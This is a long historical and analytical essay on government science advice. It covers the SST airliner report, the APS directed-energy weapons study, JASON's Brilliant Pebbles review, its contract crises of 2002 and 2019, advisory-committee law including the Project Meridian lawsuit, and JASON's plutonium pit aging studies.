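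Russell Train, who chaired the White House's environmental council, was the only important official to testify against the plane. He brought Gordon MacDonald, a Jason who had worked on the Vietnam barrier and now sat on the council. Train warned that 500 supersonic airliners could, over some years, increase the water in the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 percent and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. By 1974 researchers thought the water probably mattered less than Train had feared and the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust probably mattered more.

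In the spring of 1970 the House approved money for the supersonic airliner by 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it in December by 52 to 41, and Congress ended the project the following March, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

Primack and von Hippel thought the most effective scientist in the campaign was perhaps William Shurcliff, rather than Garwin. Shurcliff helped run a particle accelerator at Harvard and fought the airliner in his spare time, using only public information. In their view, Congress withdrew its support mainly because money was tight and other needs seemed more urgent, and expert testimony settled the matter. Garwin's government service drew attention to what he said, but the campaign did not depend on anything he had learned in confidence.

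### The lawsuit over the report

Gary Soucie, executive director of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act after the White House science office refused to release it. The office argued that the report belonged to the president and contained opinions and recommendations prepared for his use. A lower court dismissed the suit, ruling that the office was part of the president's staff, which the law did not cover.

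On April 13, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* (1971). After examining what the science office did, the court ruled that it was a government agency and that the report was one of its records. The judges did not order the report's release. They told the lower court to decide whether one of the law's exemptions applied, according to *Soucie v. David* (1971), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. The government had not formally claimed executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret.

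The lower court never had to decide, because the government released the report. The release came too late to affect any vote, but sooner than Primack and von Hippel suggest when they write that the report remained secret until long after the debate ended. ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971) appeared in August, about five months after Congress stopped the project.

### Whether advisers should speak out

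The airliner dispute shows why Primack and von Hippel wanted scientists to take such disagreements to the public. William Magruder, who ran the project, said there was no evidence that the planes were likely to cause significant environmental harm, and called this the considered opinion of the government's scientific advisers. But the government's own reviewers had reported that the noise would be intolerable. If all the reviewers had kept quiet, Magruder could have kept using their reputations to support a claim they rejected.

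There is also a good case for confidentiality. A president who expects advisers to testify against him may ask them fewer questions, show them fewer plans, and appoint people who agree with him. Advisers may also write more bluntly when they know opponents will not quote them. DuBridge added that a technical panel sees only part of what the president has to consider in making a decision.

DuBridge's argument is weak in this case. Nixon had already made his decision after receiving the panel's advice, and Congress had to decide separately about the funding. Garwin's rule let him inform Congress without revealing what he had told the president, but it works only when the important facts are public. It would not have worked for the 1967 report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam, because even the report's conclusion was secret.

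Nixon ended the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. After his reelection he accepted the members' resignations and named no successors, and he also abolished the White House science office. Many scientists blamed Garwin's testimony on the airliner, which was probably one of several reasons Nixon saw little value in the committee. But Garwin had testified more than two years earlier, and the White House had let him finish his term in 1972. Other members had opposed Nixon's missile defense plans, and many disliked the war in Vietnam. Nixon was also shrinking the White House staff, and the same reorganization abolished its space council and emergency planning office.

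### A public study of secret weapons

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to develop a defense against nuclear missiles. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", relied heavily on directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams meant to destroy missiles thousands of kilometers away). Amnon Yariv, a Caltech physicist, recalled an intense ethical and political debate without any thorough analysis of whether the technology could work. That November, the American Physical Society, the main organization of American physicists, decided to conduct such an analysis.

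The American Physical Society chose the panel and wrote the question it would study. According to the society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (1987), the 15 members included eight university professors, among them Yariv and Edwin Salpeter, who had reportedly left JASON by 1972. Six came from government-funded institutions such as Sandia and the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser, led the panel with Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, a Nobel Prize winner. An executive officer and a consultant also took part, which may be why other accounts give 16 or 17 members.

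A separate committee reviewed their work for the society. It included Panofsky, Townes and York, who had all played a part in JASON's history. Reagan's science adviser offered to look for federal funding, but the society instead raised $200,000 each from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation and paid the rest itself.

The Pentagon gave the panel access to classified information. George Pake, who chaired the review committee, said in a letter reported by Physics Today (1987) that because of this access, readers could trust that no existing secret information would overturn the panel's main conclusions.

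### Seven months of publication review

In return for access, the panel had to submit its report for review before publication. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987), the panel sent more than 800 typed pages on September 25, 1986, to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the program. The panel considered these pages free of secrets, but SDIO replied in December that about half of the report was classified.

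The two sides went through the report paragraph by paragraph just before Christmas. Members then rewrote the disputed passages, often substituting their own calculations or references to published work. At the end of January an SDIO official announced that the report would appear within a couple of weeks. Instead it went to lawyers and classification officials at SDIO, the State and Energy Departments, the three military services and the defense secretary's office.

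On March 21 Patel received a version with so many deletions that the panel rejected it. After he negotiated the return of some material, SDIO approved the report on April 10, six and a half months after receiving it. The society published it on April 23. Pake called the final deletions small but significant, and said the only serious loss was a detailed discussion of some ways an attacker could defeat the weapons.

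### How far the weapons had to go

The panel concluded that every type of directed-energy weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. It would take at least ten years of intensive research just to make an informed decision about whether the weapons could work.

| Weapon | Best result the panel cited | Improvement needed |
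|---|---|---|
| Fluoride chemical laser, powered by burning fuel | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times (later corrected to 20) |
| Iodine chemical laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser, which fires short ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser, driven by a beam of electrons | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | 100,000 to 1 million times in peak power |
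| Neutral particle beam, made of fast hydrogen atoms | Accelerators with enough current | 100 times in voltage and in the share of time the beam is on |

The free-electron entry is the peak power the panel thought necessary divided by the peak power already achieved. That entry may explain why The Scientist's *APS* (1987) gave the overall gap as 100 to 1 million times or more. The table omits X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions because the panel thought scientists first had to confirm much of the basic physics.

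The panel did not say the weapons were impossible. Petras Avizonis, a member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told a newspaper that no basic science ruled them out and the ten-year estimate was a "tremendous" overgeneralization. He objected to the summary but agreed that the engineering would be very difficult.

The day after the report came out, the society's governing council adopted a separate statement opposing any early commitment to deploying the defense. The panel had deliberately left arms control, cost and strategy out of its report. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) objected that the statement went well beyond the study and that the council had not consulted several panel members. The council was entitled to its opinion, but publishing it that week made the technical report easier to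 dismiss as politics.

### The critics and the panel's reply

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization praised the body of the report but called its conclusions "unduly pessimistic". It also complained that the report was out of date, although its own review had caused much of the delay.

Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired the missile defense program's science advisory committee, told House Republicans on May 19 that the report was not worthy of serious consideration. He compared its publication to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. Lowell Wood of Livermore and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who both worked full-time on missile defense, listed what they said were errors by factors of 10 to 100, all of which made the task look harder than it was.

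The critics were right about the first item in the summary. It gave the power of the best fluoride laser as a little over 200 kilowatts, while the body of the report put it at over 1 megawatt. In Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, the panel's leaders admitted the mistake and corrected the gap from 100-fold to 20-fold. They said SDIO's classification rules had changed during the review, which left different figures in different parts of the report. Canavan replied that SDIO had commented only on classification and that the panel was responsible for its own editing. If the panel's explanation is correct, publication review helped cause the error that the panel's critics used most effectively.

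Most of the other supposed errors came from different assumptions. The panel wanted 1,000 megawatts from an excimer laser on the ground, and Wood and Canavan said that its own formulas gave 6. Both sides accepted that a pulse had to deliver 5 kilojoules to each square centimeter of the missile, and that three-quarters of the energy would be lost on the way. Canavan assumed a spot with a radius of 10 centimeters:

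5 kJ/cm² × π × (10 cm)² × 4 ≈ 6 megajoules per pulse

The panel thought that turbulence and the long path through space via orbiting mirrors would spread the beam over an area at least 10 to 20 times larger. It therefore estimated that each shot would require 100 megajoules at the laser and 25 megajoules at the missile, the latter corresponding to a spot radius of about 40 centimeters. One laser firing ten times a second would need 1,000 megawatts. Canavan divided the work among ten lasers, each firing once a second, for a total of 60 megawatts. So a factor of ten in the alleged error comes from comparing one of his lasers with the panel's whole system, and the remaining factor of about 17 comes from the size of the spot.

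The two sides moved closer on particle beams. The summary had put the electrical power requirement at 1,000 megawatts, and the critics had put it at 30. By November the panel's estimate was 200 megawatts, and Canavan accepted that a more energetic beam would need about 80. Bloembergen and Patel reworded that passage before the report appeared in a journal, but they saw no reason to change any other conclusion.

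Publication allowed outsiders to find the error in the laser power, make the authors correct it, and see that the main remaining dispute was about how tightly a beam could be focused. Canavan and colleagues also show that both sides agreed on the basic physics.

The report's effect on the program is harder to judge. While the study was under way, SDIO had begun to favor interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, so the report cannot have caused that shift. The panel was right that nobody would deploy a substantial directed-energy defense before 2000.

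### JASON's private review of Brilliant Pebbles

By 1989 the leading interceptor design was Brilliant Pebbles, which Wood and his colleagues at Livermore had proposed. Thousands of small, cheap interceptors would orbit the Earth separately. *Brilliant Pebbles* (1992), a report by the government's auditors at GAO, explains that once a human commander had enabled the interceptors, they would choose their own targets and ram them. In April 1989 officials told the Los Angeles Times that they could build each interceptor for less than $500,000.

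SDIO itself sponsored JASON's review. It asked whether the components and control system were technically feasible and left cost to a separate study. The Jasons worked on the question in June and July. On August 23 the physicist John Cornwall, who later helped write the 1995 study of nuclear testing, briefed the head of SDIO. According to Donald Baucom's *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (2004), Cornwall reported no technological "show-stoppers" and said industry could probably build the interceptor with existing technology.

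The written report that followed in October was more cautious. The Jasons saw no "obvious" obstacle that would stop the project, but named three problems: the performance of readily available parts, the weakness of commercial electronics against nuclear explosions, and serious threats from countermeasures. They listed six kinds of countermeasure for further study, four of them secret. They liked the idea of interceptors that worked independently, because the extra interceptors needed would probably cost less than a central control system, which would also be hard to defend.

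SDIO's chief scientist, O'Dean Judd, had helped arrange the review. He told Baucom in 2001 that he had already been certain the idea was sound, and that JASON's agreement would give it important support. Some people had opposed asking the Jasons, expecting them to be biased against the idea. Judd also said that the phrase "no show-stoppers" was meant as a categorical endorsement that the press could not misread. The Jasons' own sentence does not support so strong a claim. Finding no obvious fatal flaw is much like Avizonis's point that no basic science ruled out laser weapons, and it gives little indication of whether a system would work in a war.

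The Pentagon's Defense Science Board also found no fundamental flaw. Its finding was only partly independent, because its task force met with the Jasons and other reviewers that summer.

Baucom and High Frontier's *Update 1989-90 Brilliant Pebbles Studies!* (2019), by the former SDIO director Henry Cooper, quote the same findings and caveats and treat the review as support for the program. Cooper was still using the review 30 years later to argue for interceptors in space. No public debate like the one between Canavan and the laser panel had tested JASON's assumptions, and because sponsors own JASON's reports, SDIO could decide which findings to emphasize. In 1992 the GAO noted that every estimate of the system's effectiveness came from computer simulations, and the Clinton administration dropped Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, so nobody knows whether the Jasons' guarded optimism was justified.

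### The laser guide star

Secrecy also kept a useful invention from astronomers. Turbulent air blurs the light that reaches a telescope. In adaptive optics, a sensor measures the distortion in the light of a bright star, and a computer bends a flexible mirror many times a second to cancel it. The method needs a bright star very close in the sky to the object being observed, and most of the sky has none. The Pentagon had a similar problem sending laser beams up through the atmosphere.

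In the summer of 1982 the Princeton physicist Will Happer, working with JASON, suggested making an artificial star. A laser tuned to the yellow light of sodium would excite a thin layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometers up, and the glowing spot would serve as the reference. Panofsky credits JASON with making adaptive optics practical in this way, which is a little generous. In 1981 another defense researcher, Julius Feinleib, had already proposed using laser light scattered back by the air at lower altitudes, and the Air Force tested his method first.

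The Pentagon kept the work secret until 1991 because the same technique could help an enemy aim laser weapons. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, had the same idea independently and published it in 1985, and American astronomers made a sodium guide star in Hawaii two years later. But these astronomers lacked the military's experimental results, which would have shown them that the method worked and spared them from repeating some of the research. The secrecy therefore probably delayed the engineering for astronomy by several years. Claire Max, who had joined Jason in 1983, pressed for the release of the work and then helped build a sodium guide star system for Lick Observatory in California. The system was in use by 1996.

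## How JASON lost its Pentagon contracts and survived

In 2002, DARPA ended its contract with JASON after the group refused to admit three people the agency had picked. In 2019, the Pentagon office that had taken over from DARPA declined to renew the host contract. JASON survived both times because another government office wanted its work.

### DARPA's three candidates

Late in 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. According to the newspaper report *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002), one executive worked for an Internet company and the other for a computer firm, and the engineer came from the Washington area. No Jason would name them. JASON expected members to have a strong research record, a tenured post at a research university, and time for a long summer session. After several discussions, the Jasons decided the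 three did not qualify. Roy Schwitters, a Texas physicist and a Jason since 1995, called DARPA's demand an ultimatum.

DARPA then canceled the contract, which was worth $1.5 million a year. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) put JASON's annual budget at about $3.5 million, so DARPA had provided roughly 43 percent of it. The rest came from the Energy Department, intelligence agencies and others, but it reached JASON through DARPA's contract, so JASON could not collect that money either until it had a new contract.

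DARPA's director, Tony Tether, would not discuss the dispute. His spokeswoman, Jan Walker, said that the Jasons had been very valuable in the Cold War, when they worked on physics problems such as detecting submarines. Since then, she said, much new technology development had moved toward computing, and the Jasons had chosen to stay with physics. Steven Block, a Jason who taught applied physics and biology at Stanford, replied that nearly 40 percent of the members had doctorates in other fields, including computer science, biology and chemical engineering, and that JASON had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001.

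Block's figures refute the idea that JASON was a club of aging Cold Warriors, but they don't fully rebut DARPA's criticism. More than 60 percent of the members still had physics doctorates, and reports on biology don't show that the group was strong in computing. The head of DARPA could reasonably have wanted more advice on networks and software, which would have been a good reason to ask JASON to elect more computer scientists. By the Jasons' account, DARPA instead demanded that JASON admit three particular people, only two of whom came from the computer industry.

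Several Jasons thought the agency wanted some control over their agenda, and congressional staff told Physics Today that many people on Capitol Hill considered the move political. Puzzanghera noted that some of JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's views on missile defense and on whether the country might need to resume nuclear tests. Nobody produced evidence that those findings influenced Tether's demand. John Marburger, the White House science adviser, publicly praised the group while it was looking for a new sponsor, which makes a coordinated campaign against it less likely.

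The Jasons also had help in Congress. On March 26, 2002, Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey wrote to leaders of the House committees that oversee defense. In the letter, which AIP printed in *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), he argued that JASON could take the government's money and still give unbiased advice because its members, not the Pentagon, decided who belonged.

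On May 10 the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which oversaw DARPA, signed a $3.3 million contract that ran to the end of the year. MITRE continued to manage the program. The Jasons had about 15 studies to work on that summer, according to Physics Today. Steven Koonin of Caltech, who chaired the steering committee, complained that the gap had delayed important projects, including some on counterterrorism, months after the September 11 attacks. But JASON had kept control of its membership, and none of its members had risked their livelihood by refusing DARPA's candidates.

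### How one office could stop everyone's studies

The research and engineering office sponsored JASON for the next 17 years. It also held the host contract, which ran for five years at a time, according to an official in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019).

A shared contract lets agencies such as the Census Bureau and the Agriculture Department hire the Jasons without first negotiating terms with MITRE or finding a building approved for secret work. But one office decides whether to renew the contract, and in 2019 it apparently made that decision without consulting the other agencies.

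That year's contract was due to expire on March 31. The Pentagon had begun the process of replacing it the previous November, collected bids, and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. Instead, it canceled the competition on March 28 and notified MITRE by letter. It offered a contract for a single study, which other agencies could not use to order studies of their own. A separate order paying for program management ran until April 30, after which JASON would have no money.

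The news came out on April 9 at a hearing of a House subcommittee on nuclear weapons. The subcommittee's chairman, Jim Cooper of Tennessee, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the NNSA, whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. She said she knew "something was going on" and had asked her staff to find out more. Her agency had JASON studies under way and, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019), was trying to commission two more. JASON's chair, the materials scientist Russell Hemley, said the decision had surprised him too.

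### The Pentagon's reason

A Pentagon spokeswoman, Heather Babb, told Defense News that the research office now needed only one study, and that ending the open-ended contract made "the most economic sense for the department". Inside Defense reported that JASON's studies had cost about $35 million over five years. That is about $7 million a year, or 0.001% of the Pentagon's annual budget of around $700 billion at the time.

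Wanting only one study is, on its own, a weak explanation for not renewing the host contract. The office could have renewed it, ordered that study, and let other agencies pay for theirs. According to the Pentagon's 2021 notice for the next host contract, that contract committed no money until someone placed an order.

However, somebody has to pay MITRE to run the program, no matter how many studies it produces. The research office seems to have paid at least part of this overhead for the other agencies too. An official trying to save money might well have resented that, and could have asked those agencies to share the bill. Canceling the competition three days before the contract expired left them no time to contribute.

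FAS later attributed the decision to Michael Griffin, then the undersecretary for research and engineering. His office refused to discuss the decision with Aftergood. Aftergood saw it as part of a wider effort by federal agencies to limit independent advice. The Navy had recently abolished its own research advisory committee after 73 years. In Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), Aftergood speculated that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part. Hemley would not blame politics, and without an account from Griffin, Griffin's motive is uncertain.

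Some people doubted that the loss mattered much. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across one JASON study in more than a decade of work, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official saw no sinister intent behind the decision. Loren DeJonge Schulman, who had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, thought it was a problem to cut the government off from scientists with access to secrets, but she also wanted to know who had commissioned JASON's studies and whether policymakers had found them usable. JASON would struggle to answer those questions because it has kept no formal record of what happened to its work.

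JASON's defenders could point to a specific case. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms control official at the State Department, had once paid $20,000 for a JASON review of the "hafnium bomb", a weapon its promoters said would be the size of a hand grenade and as powerful as a small atomic bomb. The Jasons found fatal flaws in the idea. Congress soon ended the program, and Zimmerman estimated the saving at tens of millions of dollars or more. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes his account. One success chosen by an admirer does not establish what an average study is worth, but it shows why the host contract mattered, because an agency could hardly buy a secret review for $20,000 if it had to set up the clearances and offices itself.

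### The NNSA steps in

On April 25 the NNSA offered to replace the Pentagon's contract with a similar one, except that it would last only eight months, starting on June 1. JASON had until May 11 to accept. The agency explained that a gap between contracts could harm studies that it and others had planned for that year. Three of these were the NNSA's own studies, on cybersecurity, detecting nuclear explosions, and the aging of plutonium in warheads.

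MITRE received the contract on June 6, about five weeks after the Pentagon's money ran out. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* gives its initial value as $5 million. The NNSA later extended it while the Pentagon worked to restore its own arrangement. Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support* puts the total at $12 million by March 2021. That is about $6.6 million a year, close to what JASON had received before.

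The rescue created a conflict of interest that attracted little comment. The NNSA maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and JASON regularly reviews that work. For almost two years, the NNSA also controlled the only way JASON could be paid. This doesn't prove that any member softened a finding, and members still had their university salaries. But the NNSA could have closed the group by letting a contract lapse, as the Pentagon had just tried to do.

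### What Congress did

On May 3, 2019, senators and representatives of both parties warned the acting defense secretary in a letter that losing JASON could damage national security. They asked for a permanent home for the group and suggested the research office, the Pentagon's office for acquisition and sustainment, or the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Federation of American Scientists saw little point in forcing JASON on an office that had no interest in it.

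Congress then passed a law directing the Defense Department to engage the Jasons "on an ongoing basis" on science, technology and national security. The department asked for no money for them in its next budget. The House added $3 million for overhead. In December 2020, FAS reported that the money was in the fiscal 2021 defense authorization bill, which was about to pass.

The law gives JASON only weak protection. The direction that FAS quotes sets no minimum number of studies, so the Pentagon could comply by ordering very few. An authorization also only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate bill. The law's main value is probably as a warning to officials that if they tried to drop JASON, they would have to deal with members of Congress who have already objected once and who use the group's reports themselves.

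### JASON's position since 2021

The Pentagon took JASON back in February 2021 under the host contract that MITRE still held in 2026. The award notice, reprinted by Defense Daily, assigned the program to the acquisition and sustainment office, one of the offices the legislators had suggested. But HigherGov lists the research and engineering office as the buyer and the Pentagon's research budget as the source of the money. JASON may therefore be back under the office that dropped it in 2019.

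Contract records and a JASON report dated March 2026 show that the group was still active that year. It publishes little, and some online accounts doubt that it still exists. By March, the Pentagon and other agencies had placed orders worth about $52.3 million under the host contract, exceeding its original ceiling of $47 million. A March 10 notice, GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), announced that the department had found it necessary to raise the ceiling. The same month, the Pentagon placed a one-year order for managing the program, worth up to $7.0 million and running to February 28, 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026).

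The records contain less detail about what the Jasons studied. The host contract's description lists cybersecurity for future satellite systems, unusual sensors, pulsed power and plutonium aging without dates, so it is hard to tell how many studies the Jasons finished in 2025, or for whom.

In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for a host for the next contract. It planned to consider only nonprofit research centers with long-term ties to the government, such as those run by MITRE, and cited the need for "unbiased research," according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

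Agencies were to have until August 27, 2026, to place orders under the old contract, and no new contract seems to have been made public by early December. The order placed in March lets MITRE keep the program running into 2027. But unless the Pentagon has extended the old contract or signed a new one, agencies cannot order new studies, and JASON again depends on a single office's decision.

### Whether the law on advisory committees applies

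Most outside panels that advise the government come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act requires a committee to have a charter, a defined purpose and a fair balance of members, and to open its meetings and records to the public. A government official must approve each meeting and its agenda, and attend. An agency can close meetings that deal with secrets, but the other requirements still apply.

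The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees that an agency establishes or uses to get advice, and the courts have read "uses" narrowly. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the act did not apply to a panel of scientists advising the Food and Drug Administration, because a contractor, a private federation of biology societies, had set up and run the panel.

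JASON probably falls outside the act for similar reasons. It works through MITRE, and its own members decide who joins and how to carry out a study. This argument is open to dispute, since ARPA paid for the group's creation and the Pentagon hires MITRE specifically to support JASON. If the act applied, the public would learn more about who the members are, but an official would control the agenda. The agency would also have to answer for the balance of the membership, which it could hardly do without some say in who joined.

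A lawsuit filed on November 2, 2026, concerns Project Meridian, a panel with a much closer connection to the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set it up on September 30 to study the future of warfare and recommend weapons and technologies. The Pentagon announced that Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both run companies that sell to the military, would lead it with Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House.

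The watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen, and POGO sued. Their *Complaint* (2026) says that the panel had already met in private at least twice and that Hegseth wanted its final recommendations by January 28, 2027. The groups argue that several members stand to profit from those recommendations and that nobody on the panel represents the opposing view. They asked the court to cancel Hegseth's memorandum, stop the panel until it complies with the act, and forbid the Pentagon to follow its advice in the meantime. They later asked for an order to preserve the panel's records, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026).

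The Pentagon replies that MITRE, JASON's host, applies safeguards against conflicts of interest to the Project Meridian panel, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Scott Amey of POGO complained in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the department was presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", which did not match Hegseth's memorandum.

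Amey's argument seems stronger. Hegseth created the panel, chose its question and set its deadline, and the Pentagon named its leaders, so MITRE's involvement does not make it a contractor's panel in the sense of the 1990 case. If a court decided otherwise, any defense secretary could avoid the act by sending a hand-picked panel's paperwork through a contractor. If a court ruled against the Pentagon because it controlled Project Meridian, the ruling would probably not affect JASON, because the Pentagon doesn't choose JASON's members.

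Anyone can request JASON's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, because the agencies hold copies. In 2019 two agencies refused requests for unclassified reports from 2016. The Agriculture Department withheld a study of methods for estimating crop production, and DARPA withheld a report called "Counterspace". Both agencies treated the reports as part of their internal deliberations, and DARPA also cited arms export rules. The Agriculture Department's refusal is more troubling, because it is hard to see what harm releasing the crop study would do.

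### Protection or a closed circle

The strongest argument for letting the Jasons choose their successors is what officials do with panels they control. FAS said, for example, that the first Trump administration had appointed political allies and people of dubious qualifications to the Defense Business Board. If the complaint about Project Meridian is accurate, some of the people advising on which weapons to buy would also be selling them.

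DARPA's objection still has some merit. Jasons must be tenured professors, which excludes even the best builders of large computer systems in industry, and only the Jasons can decide whether to relax that rule. Their membership has also been slow to change. Women made up about 10 percent of the group in 2002, and Finkbeiner found the same share in 2011. Judging by the doctorates Block counted, the share of physicists fell from a little over 60 percent to half in those years. JASON moves members to a less active advisory role at 65 to make room for newcomers, but the existing members still pick the replacements.

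On balance, the Jasons were right to refuse DARPA's candidates. A sponsor already decides what to ask, which secrets to show, whether to publish the answer and whether to pay for another study. If it also picks the advisers, they have very little independence left. A sponsor can reasonably tell JASON which fields it needs and let the group find the people, roughly as JASON's incoming head, Gerald Joyce, proposed in 2011. If DARPA had asked the Jasons to find computer scientists and they had refused, DARPA would have had a much better reason to end its sponsorship.

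## Plutonium aging: three JASON reports and a fight over publication

Every American nuclear warhead contains a pit, the plutonium core of its first stage. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits until 1989, and nearly all of those now in service date from its last 12 years. The NNSA wants to make new ones, partly because it fears the old ones will wear out. JASON has studied that risk three times, in 2006, 2019 and 2025. In the first study the Jasons concluded that most pits would last at least a century, and in the second they urged the government to start making pits again. In July 2026 the NNSA released the unclassified summary of the third study with all its text blacked out.

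### How plutonium damages itself

Pits consist mostly of plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,100 years. The share that decays in 50 years is:

1 − 2^(−50/24,100) ≈ 0.0014, or about 0.14%

A weapon would hardly notice the loss of one plutonium atom in 700. The damage comes from what each decay does to the atoms nearby. The decaying nucleus throws out an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, and recoils in the other direction as an atom of uranium. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the two together knock about 2,500 other atoms out of place. Over 50 years that comes to:

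0.00144 × 2,500 ≈ 3.6 displacements for every atom in the pit

About 90 percent of the displaced atoms quickly return to regular positions in the crystal. This self-repair, called annealing, is the main reason that old plutonium is in better condition than one would expect from the number of displaced atoms. The rest lodge in the wrong places and leave gaps. Helium also builds up in the metal, by about 400 atoms per million plutonium atoms every decade, and collects in bubbles one or two nanometers across.

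Weapons scientists worried about this for several reasons. Pits are made of a form of plutonium that is stable at room temperature only because it contains a little gallium. Damage might change parts of the metal into another form that takes up nearly 20 percent less space, which could crack the metal. The gaps might also merge into larger holes and make the pit swell, as happens to steel in nuclear reactors. Even without cracks or swelling, small changes in strength or compressibility could affect how the pit implodes and so reduce the yield of the first stage.

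To study how plutonium changes over longer periods, the laboratories age it artificially. They mix in a few percent of plutonium-238, which has a half-life of only 87 years. The sample then collects damage 14 to 16 times faster than a real pit, so it can gain 150 years' worth in about ten years. By 2015 Livermore had samples with an effective age of 200 years, which had expanded by no more than 0.25 percent and become slightly stronger. The method is limited because annealing doesn't speed up along with the damage unless the scientists also warm the sample by the right amount. Even if a pit keeps its shape in storage, it must also behave correctly while explosives crush it, which is much harder to measure.

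### Margin and uncertainty

Without nuclear tests, the laboratories judge warheads by comparing the performance margin, M, with the uncertainty, U. M is the first stage's yield beyond what it takes to ignite the second, and U is the total possible error in the estimate of M. A weapon is in good condition when M is several times U. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of JASON's 2006 study, defines the end of a pit's life as the point when M has shrunk to the size of U.

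Suppose that aging reduces the margin by an amount S each year, and that scientists know S only to within an error of δS. A simple and cautious estimate of the lifetime is then:

T = (M0 − U0) / (S + δS)

M0 and U0 are the values for a new pit. The real values are secret, but invented numbers show how the calculation works. With a margin of 3, an uncertainty of 1, and both S and δS equal to 0.01 a year, the pit lasts 100 years. If better experiments cut δS to 0.002, the estimate rises to 167 years, although the pit hasn't changed. If δS is still 0.01 but the initial margin is only 1.5, the same plutonium lasts 25 years.

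A pit's lifetime therefore depends on its metal, the weapon around it, and how much scientists know. Engineers can extend that lifetime without altering the pit, for instance by changing the boost gas. Hemley and colleagues concluded that aging was a secondary problem compared with maintaining the margins. They warned that for weapons with small margins, different ways of handling the errors would produce different lifetime estimates.

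### The 2006 study

The Energy Department originally estimated that pits would last 45 years, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. By that estimate, the oldest pits now in service would have expired in about 2023. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another critic of the weapons program, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review, and he did through an amendment to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2004. The NNSA assigned the review to JASON and wrote the questions for it to answer.

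The Jasons reviewed an assessment that Los Alamos and Livermore were preparing, and did no experiments of their own. Scientists from the two laboratories briefed them at intervals from July 2004 to June 2006. The report had 13 authors, including Drell, Dyson and John Cornwall, who had led the Brilliant Pebbles briefing. They had records of old nuclear tests that used pits of various ages, some with measurements accurate to 1 to 3 percent. They also had laboratory studies of naturally and artificially aged plutonium, and computer simulations of how a first stage would perform as its plutonium changed.

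The Jasons found no sign in the test records of any aging effect that would harm the weapons within a century. Most types of first stage had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", and the laboratories already had ways to fix the others. Nobody had seen plutonium swell as reactor steel does, and the Jasons gave a theoretical reason to think it never would.

The laboratories were more cautious. Arms Control Wonk (2006) quoted an NNSA announcement that put their minimum lifetime for most pits at 85 years. Both figures are minimums, so they are compatible, but the difference matters when planning a pit factory.

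The oldest naturally aged samples were then 44 years old, and the artificially aged ones had reached the equivalent of 65 years. The Jasons acknowledged that they were therefore extrapolating. They asked the laboratories to produce plutonium with the equivalent of a century or more of damage. They also wanted much better measurements of its strength under the extreme conditions of an implosion, because most existing measurements came from slow tests at room temperature.

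### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The study came out during an argument over a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the George W. Bush administration had wanted to develop since 2004. The first version would have had a newly designed pit. Officials gave two reasons for it: doubts about the old warheads and the need to keep designers and factories in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* argued that the Jasons had removed much of the first reason, but predicted that this would make little difference because the second was the real one.

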